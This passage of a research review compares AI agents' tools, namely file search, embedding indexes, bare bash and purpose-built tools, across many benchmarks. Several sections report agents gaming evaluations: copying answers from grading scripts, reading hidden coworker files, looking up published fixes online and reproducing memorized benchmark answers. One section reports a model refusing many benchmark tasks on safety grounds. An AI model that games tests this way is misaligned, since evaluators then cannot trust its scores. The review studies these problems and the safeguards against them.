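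| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | Oolong, synthetic | Oolong, real | LongBench-v2 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in prompt | 20.0 | 59.2 | 22.5 | 61.0 | 27.0 |
| One index lookup | 65.0 | 45.5 | 13.4 | 50.5 | 47.0 |
| Agent with an index | 72.5 | 31.4 | 19.1 | 59.0 | 49.0 |
| File search (Codex) | 88.5 | 71.8 | 33.7 | 61.5 | 56.0 |

File search scored highest on all five tests, but its lead varied widely. The scores for putting documents in the prompt aren't a fair comparison on BrowseComp-Plus and Natural Questions, because those collections were far too large to fit, so the model saw only a random sample.

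The Oolong results show that an index is least suitable for counting, which requires finding every relevant item. An index that returns the best ten chunks will leave most of them out. The shell agent instead wrote a program that went through the whole text. Its programs could be crude. To find contradictory pairs of sentences, one program looked for words such as "no", "not" and "never", and the agent added more patterns after inspecting the results.

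On LongBench-v2, the agent that searched files scored almost the same as GPT-5 with the text in its prompt. The agent wrote hardly any code for these questions. The close scores are consistent with the small gain that Cheng and colleagues found on long documents.

The 16-point lead over the agent with an index on BrowseComp-Plus is too large to be chance, but the agents differed in more than the index. Codex is a full shell agent, while the other could only query the index and open documents. When Cao and colleagues gave Codex an embedding index as well, it scored 84.0, still far ahead of the simpler agent. A keyword index lowered its score to 78.5. Agents with an index ran fewer searches of their own, and Cao and colleagues suspect these agents relied on the index's imperfect rankings. In a smaller test with 100 questions, however, the embedding index made almost no difference (90 with it,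 89 without).

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, ran a larger test on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% correctly with file search, at a total cost of $1,016, and 69.0% with an embedding index, at $1,440. The harness again differed, because the file-search agent ran in Claude Code. In a test on 100 questions with a simpler harness and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano, the embedding index scored 45%, file search with only grep and a file reader scored 61%, and file search with full bash scored 73%.

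The embedding index was better than bash at finding relevant documents. GPT-5.4 nano found 57% of them with the index and only 28% with bash. Of the 176 questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly only with file search, the index had found at least one relevant document for 142 and all the relevant documents for 59. The advantage of file search therefore came mostly from what the agent did after finding a document, such as searching inside it for a name and reading the surrounding lines.

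Li and colleagues also report a lead of 30.7 points over the best index-based agent across six question-answering tests. This lead is weak evidence about search methods, because the comparison is between Sonnet 4.6 and a model with 14 billion parameters.

File search did much worse in larger collections. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated ones, accuracy on a 100-question sample fell by 13.6 points and the average number of tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5% and 20 runs reached the tool-call limit. Even with all of Wikipedia to search, however, Codex scored 56.0 on Natural Questions, probably because those questions tend to name the thing they ask about, which gives the agent a search term.

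Some newer systems use an index to narrow the collection before the agent searches it. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes one that uses BM25 to select a subset of documents, which the agent then searches with shell commands, and another that lets the agent fetch more documents into its folder as it works. The paper's own method keeps the whole collection available but uses relevance scores to decide which files the agent searches first.

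### Structured data

File search can be a poor choice for data that fits naturally in a database. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) gave three agents the same questions about issues and proposed code changes from GitHub. One agent queried a database in SQL. The other two had the same data in about 68,000 files, and one used bash while the other used simple tools for searching and reading files.

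| Agent | Accuracy | Tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 s |
| File tools | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 s |
| Bash | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 s |

The bash agent wrote elaborate commands, but a question such as "How many open issues mention 'security'?" takes one line of SQL.

These first figures were partly wrong. Commands that should have taken milliseconds timed out after ten seconds because just-bash, the simulated bash used in the test, was slow with so many files. The bash agent also didn't know how the files were organised. Five questions were ambiguous or had wrong expected answers, and a data-loading error had shifted some results by one. The SQL agent had scored 100% before these corrections, so it had presumably matched the answer key even where the key was wrong.

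Goyal writes that the gap "narrowed significantly" after the repairs, but gives no new score for bash. The only revised figure is for an agent with both bash and the database, which consistently reached 100% but used about twice as many tokens as SQL alone. It ran SQL queries and then checked the results with grep. SQL alone occasionally gave a wrong answer in the later runs.

Both companies behind the test sell related products. Goyal works at Braintrust, which makes software for evaluating AI systems. Vercel, which Goyal credits with correcting the answer key, makes just-bash. Goyal's main lesson, that detailed evaluation is what improves agents, is also an argument for buying Braintrust's product. But the initial result was unfavorable to Vercel's tool, and the code for the test is public.

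### Files as memory

Files can also hold what an agent learned earlier in a long task. *PRO-LONG* (2026) distinguishes an agent's accessed state, the text in its context window, from its accessible state, which it can reach only through tools. Moving text from the accessed state to the accessible state frees up space in the context window. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the output of a single test run can take up 30,000 tokens. The paper's harness saves long outputs to a file and leaves a short note in the history, so the agent can open the file if it needs to.

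Shorter histories go with better results. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* finds that successful runs usually stay below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. But harder problems also lead to longer runs, so this doesn't prove that a long history causes failure. Li and colleagues tested the effect more directly by deleting old search results from the history while leaving the documents on disk. Accuracy was 77% with the deletions and 72% without. On 100 questions that difference could easily be chance, but the result suggests that deleting old results does little harm when the agent can search again.

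Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, tested memory of past conversations with 116 questions about long chat histories. When the search results went straight into the agent's history, grep beat an embedding index in all ten combinations of model and harness tested, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. Many of the answers were dates, numbers or stated preferences, which grep can find if the agent guesses a nearby word.

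The comparison has some weaknesses. In five of the ten combinations, the agent began with 15 passages from the embedding index even when it could use only grep afterwards. Also, with the same questions and full histories, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with grep in one experiment and 94.0% in another. That unexplained difference is larger than most of grep's leads.

Sen and colleagues also tried saving the search results to a file that the agent had to open. With this setup, the embedding index scored higher in five of the ten combinations. GPT-5.4's score in Codex with grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the stored conversations were the same. Saving text to a file only helps if the agent reliably reads it.

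Saved text can also go out of date. *StateTape* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a function and later edits it, which leaves the old version in the history. Notes that people write for agents can go out of date too. Many programmers keep project instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of current practice, lists two 2026 studies of such files under "null or conflicting" results. The review's outside evidence for saving an agent's working notes as files is a company blog post and an interview.

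### Where file search wins

File search is the best-supported choice when a question depends on exact names or figures, or requires following a chain of clues or counting across a whole text, and the collection has no more than about 100,000 documents. It also suits files that change often, because there is no index to rebuild. For a document that fits in the prompt, the main reason to use file search is to save tokens, since the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak.

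An index works better when the agent can't predict a document's wording. In *Keyword search is all you need*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026) saw this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Its keyword searches reached 80% of an embedding index's score on Paul Graham's essays and almost 100% on technical documents about a blockchain, and they beat the index on financial filings. Newer models are better at guessing alternative words, so the gap on essays may have shrunk. An index is also cheaper for large numbers of simple questions. In Cao and colleagues' tests, file search cost 4 to 19 times as much per question as a single lookup.

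Telling the agent how a document is organised is an easy way to improve both grep and embedding search. In *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026), a grep agent's average accuracy rose from 55% to 65% when its prompt included the document's section headings, and agents with an embedding index improved too.

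## Experiments comparing a bare shell with purpose-built tools

A shell agent can do all its work through bash, or it can also have tools designed for particular jobs, such as viewing part of a file or replacing a few lines. In 2024, a model repaired noticeably more software with purpose-built tools than with a bare shell. By 2026 that advantage had mostly disappeared for strong models, though some weaker models still need the purpose-built tools. On simulated office work, strong models did much better with bash than with a set of typed tools.

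### SWE-agent

The best-known case for purpose-built tools comes from Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 problems from SWE-bench, each of which asks for a fix to a real issue in a Python package. The model attempted the problems in three setups:

| Setup | Solved | Average cost of a solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant files in the prompt, no interaction | 2.67% | $0.13 |
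| Bare shell | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| Shell with purpose-built interface | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The non-interactive baseline tested GPT-4 Turbo with almost no tools. A keyword index chose the files that best matched the issue, and the model wrote a fix without running anything. Adding a bare shell raised the share of issues solved by about 8 percentage points, and the purpose-built interface raised it by another 7. The bare-shell agent relied more on a demonstration in its prompt. Without the demonstration, it solved only 7.33% of issues, while the agent with the full interface lost 1.7 points.

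Yang and colleagues argued that a shell suits people better than it suits language models. A person can skim past irrelevant output, but a model has to process all of it, and bash gives no warning when an edit leaves a file broken. They kept the ordinary shell and added three kinds of command:

- The file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a given line.
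- The search commands list the places where a word occurs, up to 50 matches. If there are more, they list none and suggest a narrower search.
- The editor replaces a range of lines with new text and displays the result. A linter, which is a program that checks code for errors, examines each edit. If the edit would break the file, for example with an extra bracket, the editor discards it and shows the model what went wrong.

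The harness also shortened the history by reducing every output except the last five to a single line.

To find out which parts mattered, Yang and colleagues changed one at a time:

| Version of the interface | Solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| Editor without the linter | 15.0% |
| No editor | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
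| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history | 15.0% |

The editor mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, which is awkward for changes to several lines. The model then solved slightly fewer problems than it did with the bare shell, so the viewer and the search commands seem to have added little without the editor. On the full benchmark of 2,294 problems, the linter rejected at least one edit in more than half of the runs.

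A badly designed tool could be worse than none. Yang and colleagues modelled one search tool on text editors for people, so it showed one match at a time. A person stops at a promising match, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through all of them, which could use up its budget or its context window.

Many of these differences are small for a test of this size. A three-point difference is nine problems, which could easily be chance. The 7-point advantage over the bare shell is 21 problems, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points if the two runs count as independent samples. Yang and colleagues had also chosen the viewer's length and how to handle history by trying several settings, so it isn't surprising that the alternatives did worse.

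Later models depended less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in the bash-only mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in the much more elaborate OpenHands, a difference of four problems.

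### Bash alone against a full tool set

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one harness and ran it in two versions to isolate the effect of the tools. The full version had bash and seven typed tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and for fetching web pages. The other had bash but none of these tools.

The experiments tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion). The tasks were the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

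| Model | Full tool set | Bash only | Difference | Cost per task, tools | Cost per task, bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-bench Verified* | | | | | |
| Nemotron 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | −15.0* | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| Nemotron 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | −1.6 | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| Nemotron 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | +3.6* | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| Mistral | 68.6% | 45.4% | −23.2* | $3.14 | $1.72 |
| *Terminal-Bench 2.1* | | | | | |
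| Nemotron 30B | 13.5% | 3.4% | −10.1* | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron 120B | 28.1% | 23.6% | −4.5 | $0.28 | $0.41 |
| Nemotron 550B | 44.9% | 50.6% | +5.6 | $2.43 | $1.70 |
| Mistral | 37.1% | 43.8% | +6.7 | $2.22 | $2.75 |

The significance test, McNemar's, uses only the tasks that a model solved with one version and failed with the other, and Terminal-Bench had few of these. The 550B model's lead with bash is five tasks and Mistral's is six, so neither is good evidence on its own.

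The smallest model failed with bash mainly because it kept calling tools that weren't there. It had learned particular tool calls in training and made them instead of writing the equivalent shell commands. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15, which made the runs cheap. The low score therefore reflects the tool calls the model learned in training as well as its programming ability.

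The largest model used bash to do more in each step. On SWE-bench it made 32% fewer calls than with the full tool set, and its largest edit to a file was typically 54 lines long instead of 18. It returned to files it had already edited 1.5 times per problem instead of 4.6. This halved the cost. The 550B model saved 52% on SWE-bench but only 30% on Terminal-Bench, where Mistral's costs went up. These figures don't support Fan and colleagues' claim that bash saves money especially on command-line tasks.

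Mistral was the exception among the four models. It had the highest SWE-bench score with the full tool set but lost a third of it with bash alone. About 33% of its bash-only runs ended without any file edits, compared with 1% with the full tool set. Fan and colleagues conclude that Mistral depends on typed tools for this kind of work. But Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a public leaderboard, lists Mistral Medium 3.5 at 66.4% in mini-SWE-agent, also with bash alone. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from Fan and colleagues' setup, perhaps the prompt or the output limit, rather than from bash itself.

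The comparison also changed more than the list of tools, because edits through bash lacked two protections that edits with the typed tools had. The typed tools blocked edits to any file the model hadn't read, and the harness automatically checked Python files after each edit, much as SWE-agent's linter did.

In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the tools' abilities equal and change only their form. They gave three models ten attempts at each of 65 software problems in each of six setups. One setup had only bash. Another added simple tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files, all of which bash can already do.

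Solve rates were similar across the setups, but the simple tools made success more repeatable. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, the chance that five attempts at a problem would all succeed rose from 4.6% to 10.6%. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 29.0% to 30.4%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 29.6% to 31.3%. Xu and colleagues think the tools helped by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, errors that Qwen3-Coder-30B made far more often than the other two models. The improvements were about the same size when they ran 30 attempts per problem with Qwen3-Coder-30B and Kimi K2.5.

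The two stronger models used more tokens with the simple tools because they split up work that would have fitted into one bash command. Another setup, in which the model could only write Python, took 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than bash for similar solve rates, although Qwen3-Coder-30B became less consistent. Giving the models a notepad for their reasoning made little difference, because they mostly wrote down what they would have written anyway.

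Products that come with many tools don't seem to depend on them either. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) restricted Claude Code and Codex CLI to bash alone or to a single tool for running code. Pass rates didn't change, and the cheapest version depended on the agent and the type of task.

The harness can now do some of what purpose-built tools used to do. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026) describes rebuilding a coding agent with only bash and a viewer for images and video. Schmid had earlier recommended separate tools for reading and editing files because a careless command could flood the context window or corrupt a file. The new harness truncates long outputs, reports errors and timeouts, and blocks forbidden paths for every command. Images still need their own tool because a shell returns only text.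 Schmid found the results equal to or better than those with separate tools, but gives no scores.

### Office work

In all these software experiments, the agents with extra tools kept a way to run code. Mak and colleagues also tested agents without a shell. They compared five interfaces, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

- typed tools only
- programs that can call the typed tools but do nothing else
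- bash and typed tools together
- bash only
- bash with a folder where the agent could save scripts for later tasks

The two benchmarks were TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with 174 tasks, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The table shows the average score, including partial credit, and the cost per task.

| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
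|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% ($1.20) | 45.3% ($0.66) | 41.1% ($0.73) | 39.8% ($0.52) |
| Programs over typed tools | 52.9% ($0.64) | 45.1% ($0.54) | 40.1% ($0.61) | 37.8% ($0.48) |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2% ($0.55) | 66.3% ($0.60) | 47.2% ($0.60) | 45.5% ($0.42) |
| Bash | 69.4% ($0.37) | 67.1% ($0.56) | 48.5% ($0.48) | 44.6% ($0.40) |
| Bash with saved scripts | 67.1% ($0.35) | 66.4% ($0.61) | 46.9% ($0.50) | 45.9% ($0.44) |

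Agents scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher with bash than with typed tools in the simulated company, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents. Bash was also cheaper in all four comparisons. In the simulated company, agents fully solved about half of the tasks with bash, twice as many as with typed tools. Averaged over both models, the 95% interval for bash's lead was 20.6 to 29.0 points in the simulated company and 3.6 to 8.7 points on APEX-Agents.

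Bash's larger lead on TheAgentCompany is partly a result of how Mak and colleagues designed the typed tools. The benchmark came with no typed tools for language models, so they wrote all 60, none of which can run a program. It simulates a software company, where some work requires running programs, and bash had its largest lead in software engineering. A different set of typed tools might have done much better. The 20 typed tools for APEX-Agents came with that benchmark, and bash's lead there was about a quarter as large.

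Bash might do better than typed tools because it lets a model combine many operations in one step, or because it lets the model do things that typed tools can't. Programs over typed tools offer only the first advantage. On average, they beat ordinary typed tools by 3.5 points in the simulated company, compared with 24.6 for bash, and did slightly worse than ordinary typed tools on APEX-Agents. This suggests that bash's extra abilities matter more than combining operations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because about a third of the program calls in the simulated company failed, so the models may not have been using that interface well.

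Adding typed tools did not measurably improve scores for agents that already had bash. Bash with typed tools scored 0.6 points lower than bash alone in the simulated company and 0.2 points lower on APEX-Agents, both well within the margins of error. Opus 4.8 used roughly twice as many tokens with the extra tools. Saved scripts didn't raise scores either, although the agents reused at least about half of them in later tasks. All five interfaces scored about the same in corporate law, presumably because those tasks are difficult for the legal judgment they require, not the file handling.

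A shell also makes some kinds of cheating easier. During development, Mak and colleagues noticed that some agents with bash copied answers from the grading scripts in the benchmark's public code repository. Others read the files that controlled the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. For the runs they report, they blocked access to the repository and encrypted the coworkers' information. Without these measures, bash's lead would probably have looked larger.

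### Bare shells and commercial products

Claude Code and Codex add much more to a model than a few file tools. They have long system prompts, to-do lists, ways of shortening the history and, in Claude Code's case, subagents that the main agent can start for a search or a plan. Their developers have also tuned them for their own models. Vals AI lists two models on SWE-bench Verified both in mini-SWE-agent and in commercial products:

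| Model | Harness | Solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

Both models solved more problems with the bare shell, but Claude Code and Codex took about a quarter of the time and cost half as much or less. The products may simply have done less work on each problem, perhaps because of different default settings. If so, their lower scores are not evidence that their tools hindered the models.

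METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared harnesses by time horizon in a February 2026 note. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own ReAct harness, a simple loop. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of many random resamples of the data, so the two harnesses were nearly tied.

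METR tested GPT-5 in both Codex and its own Triframe harness, and Codex did better in 14.5% of the resamples. The result favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Triframe also isn't a bare shell. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals.

METR's researcher mentions several reasons why the products might have done worse than they could have. The products are mostly for people who check in on the agent's work, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. Claude Code once kept to a four-step plan after its solution had turned out to be poor. The token limit does not seem to have been the problem, because Claude Code's result barely changed when METR raised the limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million.

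Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the most careful comparison of a bare shell with finished products. They tested seven models in the bare-shell mini-SWE-agent and in two products, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Repeating many of the runs unchanged showed how much scores vary by chance. They also cut off network access, because in early runs with web access the DeepSeek and Qwen agents had looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts.

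On about 445 problems from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code averaged 0.2 points more than mini-SWE-agent across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 with mini-SWE-agent, 38 with OpenCode, and 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome on 13% of these 45 problems, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while switching models changed 26%.

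The repeats also show that a single run can easily mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference within that run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. The same caution applies to the 3.6-point lead for bash with the largest Nemotron model and to the 2.8-point gap between mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code on Vals AI's leaderboard, since both appear to rest on single runs.

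Liu and Han also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with parts removed. The agent's score on the 45 hardest problems stayed within one problem of its usual result when they removed the file-editing tools, when they removed the shell but kept the file tools, and when they used a year-old release. So a strong model with good file tools may not need a shell to repair software, although 45 problems are too few to detect a moderate difference. This result is compatible with bash's large lead in the simulated company, where agents without a shell lacked abilities that some tasks needed.

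*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used a harder test, giving four models 58 chains of coding tasks in mini-SWE-agent and in three richer harnesses: Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi. None of the richer harnesses raised any model's score either. In five of the twelve comparisons, the richer harness did worse than mini-SWE-agent by more than chance would explain.

### Does the harness matter less as models improve?

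The software results fit this claim fairly well. GPT-4 Turbo gained 7 points from a purpose-built interface in 2024, and scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied by 20 points between harnesses. Two years later, strong models did about equally well in mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code. Richer harnesses gave Claude Opus 5.5 no clear advantage even though its scores left room for improvement. It solved only about 80% of Liu and Han's hardest problems and 39 of the 58 chains in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

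A model needs both general ability and knowledge of the interface it is given. The smallest Nemotron model failed with bash largely because it had learned to use other tools. Models since 2024 have had much more training on shell work, which may explain the narrowing gap between a bare shell and purpose-built tools just as well as their greater general ability does.

Some of the remaining differences come from details that have little to do with tools. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it stopped when a response reached the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest problems. How a harness is connected to a benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1%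 with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the main evidence against the claim. Starace tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model ran in a simple loop and in two harnesses with a separate planning step. Starace had predicted that the most capable models' scores would vary least across these setups. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score instead varied by 28 points, more than the scores of the smaller Claude models, and was lowest in the simple loop.

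This result is weaker than it looks. The simple loop had a web browser, whereas the other harnesses had a search tool, so better search might explain much of the difference. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning, which probably makes a planning step more useful. The 28-point difference excludes runs that failed because of a software fault, and counting those runs as wrong answers halves it to 14 points. All three harnesses had bash, so the experiment doesn't test whether a shell is enough, but it does show that harnesses can still matter for a strong model outside programming.

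Managing the history still matters when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model 169 software problems and a window of 20,480 tokens. It solved 43 with the full history and 72 when the harness shortened old outputs and stepped in if the agent repeated itself or stalled. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern across four models. On SWE-bench Verified, managing the history added an average of 35.7 points with a window of 32,000 tokens and 2.7 points with 128,000. A bare loop such as mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens its history, therefore suits models with large windows best.

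The harness also affects cost, and the effect is hard to predict. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that harnesses running the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, but some used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent cost about half as much as Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash, but slightly more with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because that model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and reread a growing history at each one.

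## Benchmark scores of shell-only agents in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the SWE-bench team reported that mini-SWE-agent, with bash as its only tool, solved 65% of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. By September 2026, the best score with this agent was 97.0%. The agent hardly changed in that time, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from the models. The scores don't measure how many of the problems the models could have solved without a shell.

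### The same harness for every model

Vals AI and the SWE-bench team run every model in mini-SWE-agent with the same instructions, so that differences in score come from the models and not from each developer's choice of harness and prompt. The SWE-bench team also deliberately avoids tuning the agent to raise scores.

Vals AI acknowledges that some models would do better in a harness that suits them. The score also depends on how well a model uses bash, because a model that understands a problem can still fail it by making a faulty edit with `sed`.

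Vals AI's leaderboard has 88 entries. The table shows seven of them, all with mini-SWE-agent, and splits the problems by how long a programmer would need for each. (It leaves out three problems that take more than four hours.)

| Model | Solved | Cost per problem | Under 15 min (194 problems) | 15 min to 1 h (261) | 1 to 4 h (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | $0.27 | 84% | 65% | 26% |
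| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | $0.77 | 88% | 74% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | $1.36 | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | $1.92 | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | $2.05 | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | $0.10 | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Claude Opus 5 solved 140 more problems than GPT-5, a model from August 2025. The improvement was steepest on problems that take one to four hours, but there are only 42 of these. About 60% of the additional solved problems came from the much larger group of problems that take 15 minutes to an hour.

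High scores also became cheap. Claude Opus 5 solved three more problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro but cost 13 times as much, mostly because of its higher price per token, as it used only 1.4 times as many tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model, scored 88.8% at about one cent per problem, matching the score of Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $1.92 per problem.

Two evaluators can get different scores from the same model in the same harness. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the SWE-bench team's own results, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6%. Vals AI has them in the opposite order, at 76.4% and 78.2%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the two evaluators differ by 3.4 points. Differences in reasoning settings, output limits and agent version may explain some of this. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text, while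 version 2 uses the model's built-in tool-calling format, and the SWE-bench team warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. A difference of two or three points between models therefore means little, but a rise of 32 points is far too large to be explained by differences in setup.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Vals AI no longer runs new models on SWE-bench Verified because the scores are saturated, meaning they are too close to the maximum to tell models apart. The top seven models are within 2 points of each other, a difference of ten problems that could easily be due to chance.

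OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for other reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In about a third of the audited problems, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. One test, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if it gives that function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behavior outside the described task. One problem's description covers a single bug in a number-theory function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three issues, and they check all three.

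The answers had also leaked, because the problems come from public code repositories that AI developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier. Memorized details can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including one whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. The description doesn't explicitly ask for this parameter, but the model noted in its written reasoning that the real project added it around that time.

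If the 82 faulty problems could not be solved legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. Either it remembered or guessed what the tests required, or the faults were less of an obstacle than OpenAI thought. The second explanation may be partly right, because Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmark tests, estimates that only 5–10% of the problems have errors. Even at that rate, Opus 5 would have solved at least 10 faulty problems.

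A shell can also let a model look up the answer to a problem instead of solving it. Each problem comes with a copy of the project's repository, whose history can include the later fix. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the date of the issue. It also blocks network access. When Liu and Han left the network on, some agents looked up the published fix in most of their attempts. In describing its method, Vals AI mentions isolated sandboxes but neither of these precautions, so copying may have contributed to the highest scores.

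OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems. It found leaks there too, but they were rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### Terminal-Bench and ProgramBench

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work than software repair. Each task gives the agent a written instruction and a container, where it works through a terminal until it finishes or runs out of time. A program then checks the result. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, the agent has to keep track of the files and running processes, and plan the steps itself because the instruction doesn't list them.

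How a benchmark checks an agent's work affects how far its scores can be trusted. Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs its tests in a second container. The harness copies the agent's finished files into it, so the agent cannot tamper with the tests. These files can be database snapshots, formal proofs, engineering drawings or musical scores. Before accepting a task, the Terminal-Bench team tries it with an agent that attempts to cheat. Agents may use the internet but are told not to look for solutions to the task, an instruction the team describes as "surprisingly effective".

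The previous version, 2.1, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some gave a valid solution too few resources to finish, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. A model could therefore score higher on 2.1 than on 2.0 without being better.

Version 2.1 is now close to saturated as well. On October 1, 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3%, both in Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's harness. Opus 5.5 cost $0.50 per task and GPT-6 Astra $1.34. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same, 87.4%, in another harness, Codex CLI.

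Even with a fixed harness, a score may reflect the work of more than one model. Anthropic reported 84.3% for Claude Fable 5 on this version, but R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) notes that Fable 5 refused on safety grounds in 20.9% of the attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over in those cases.

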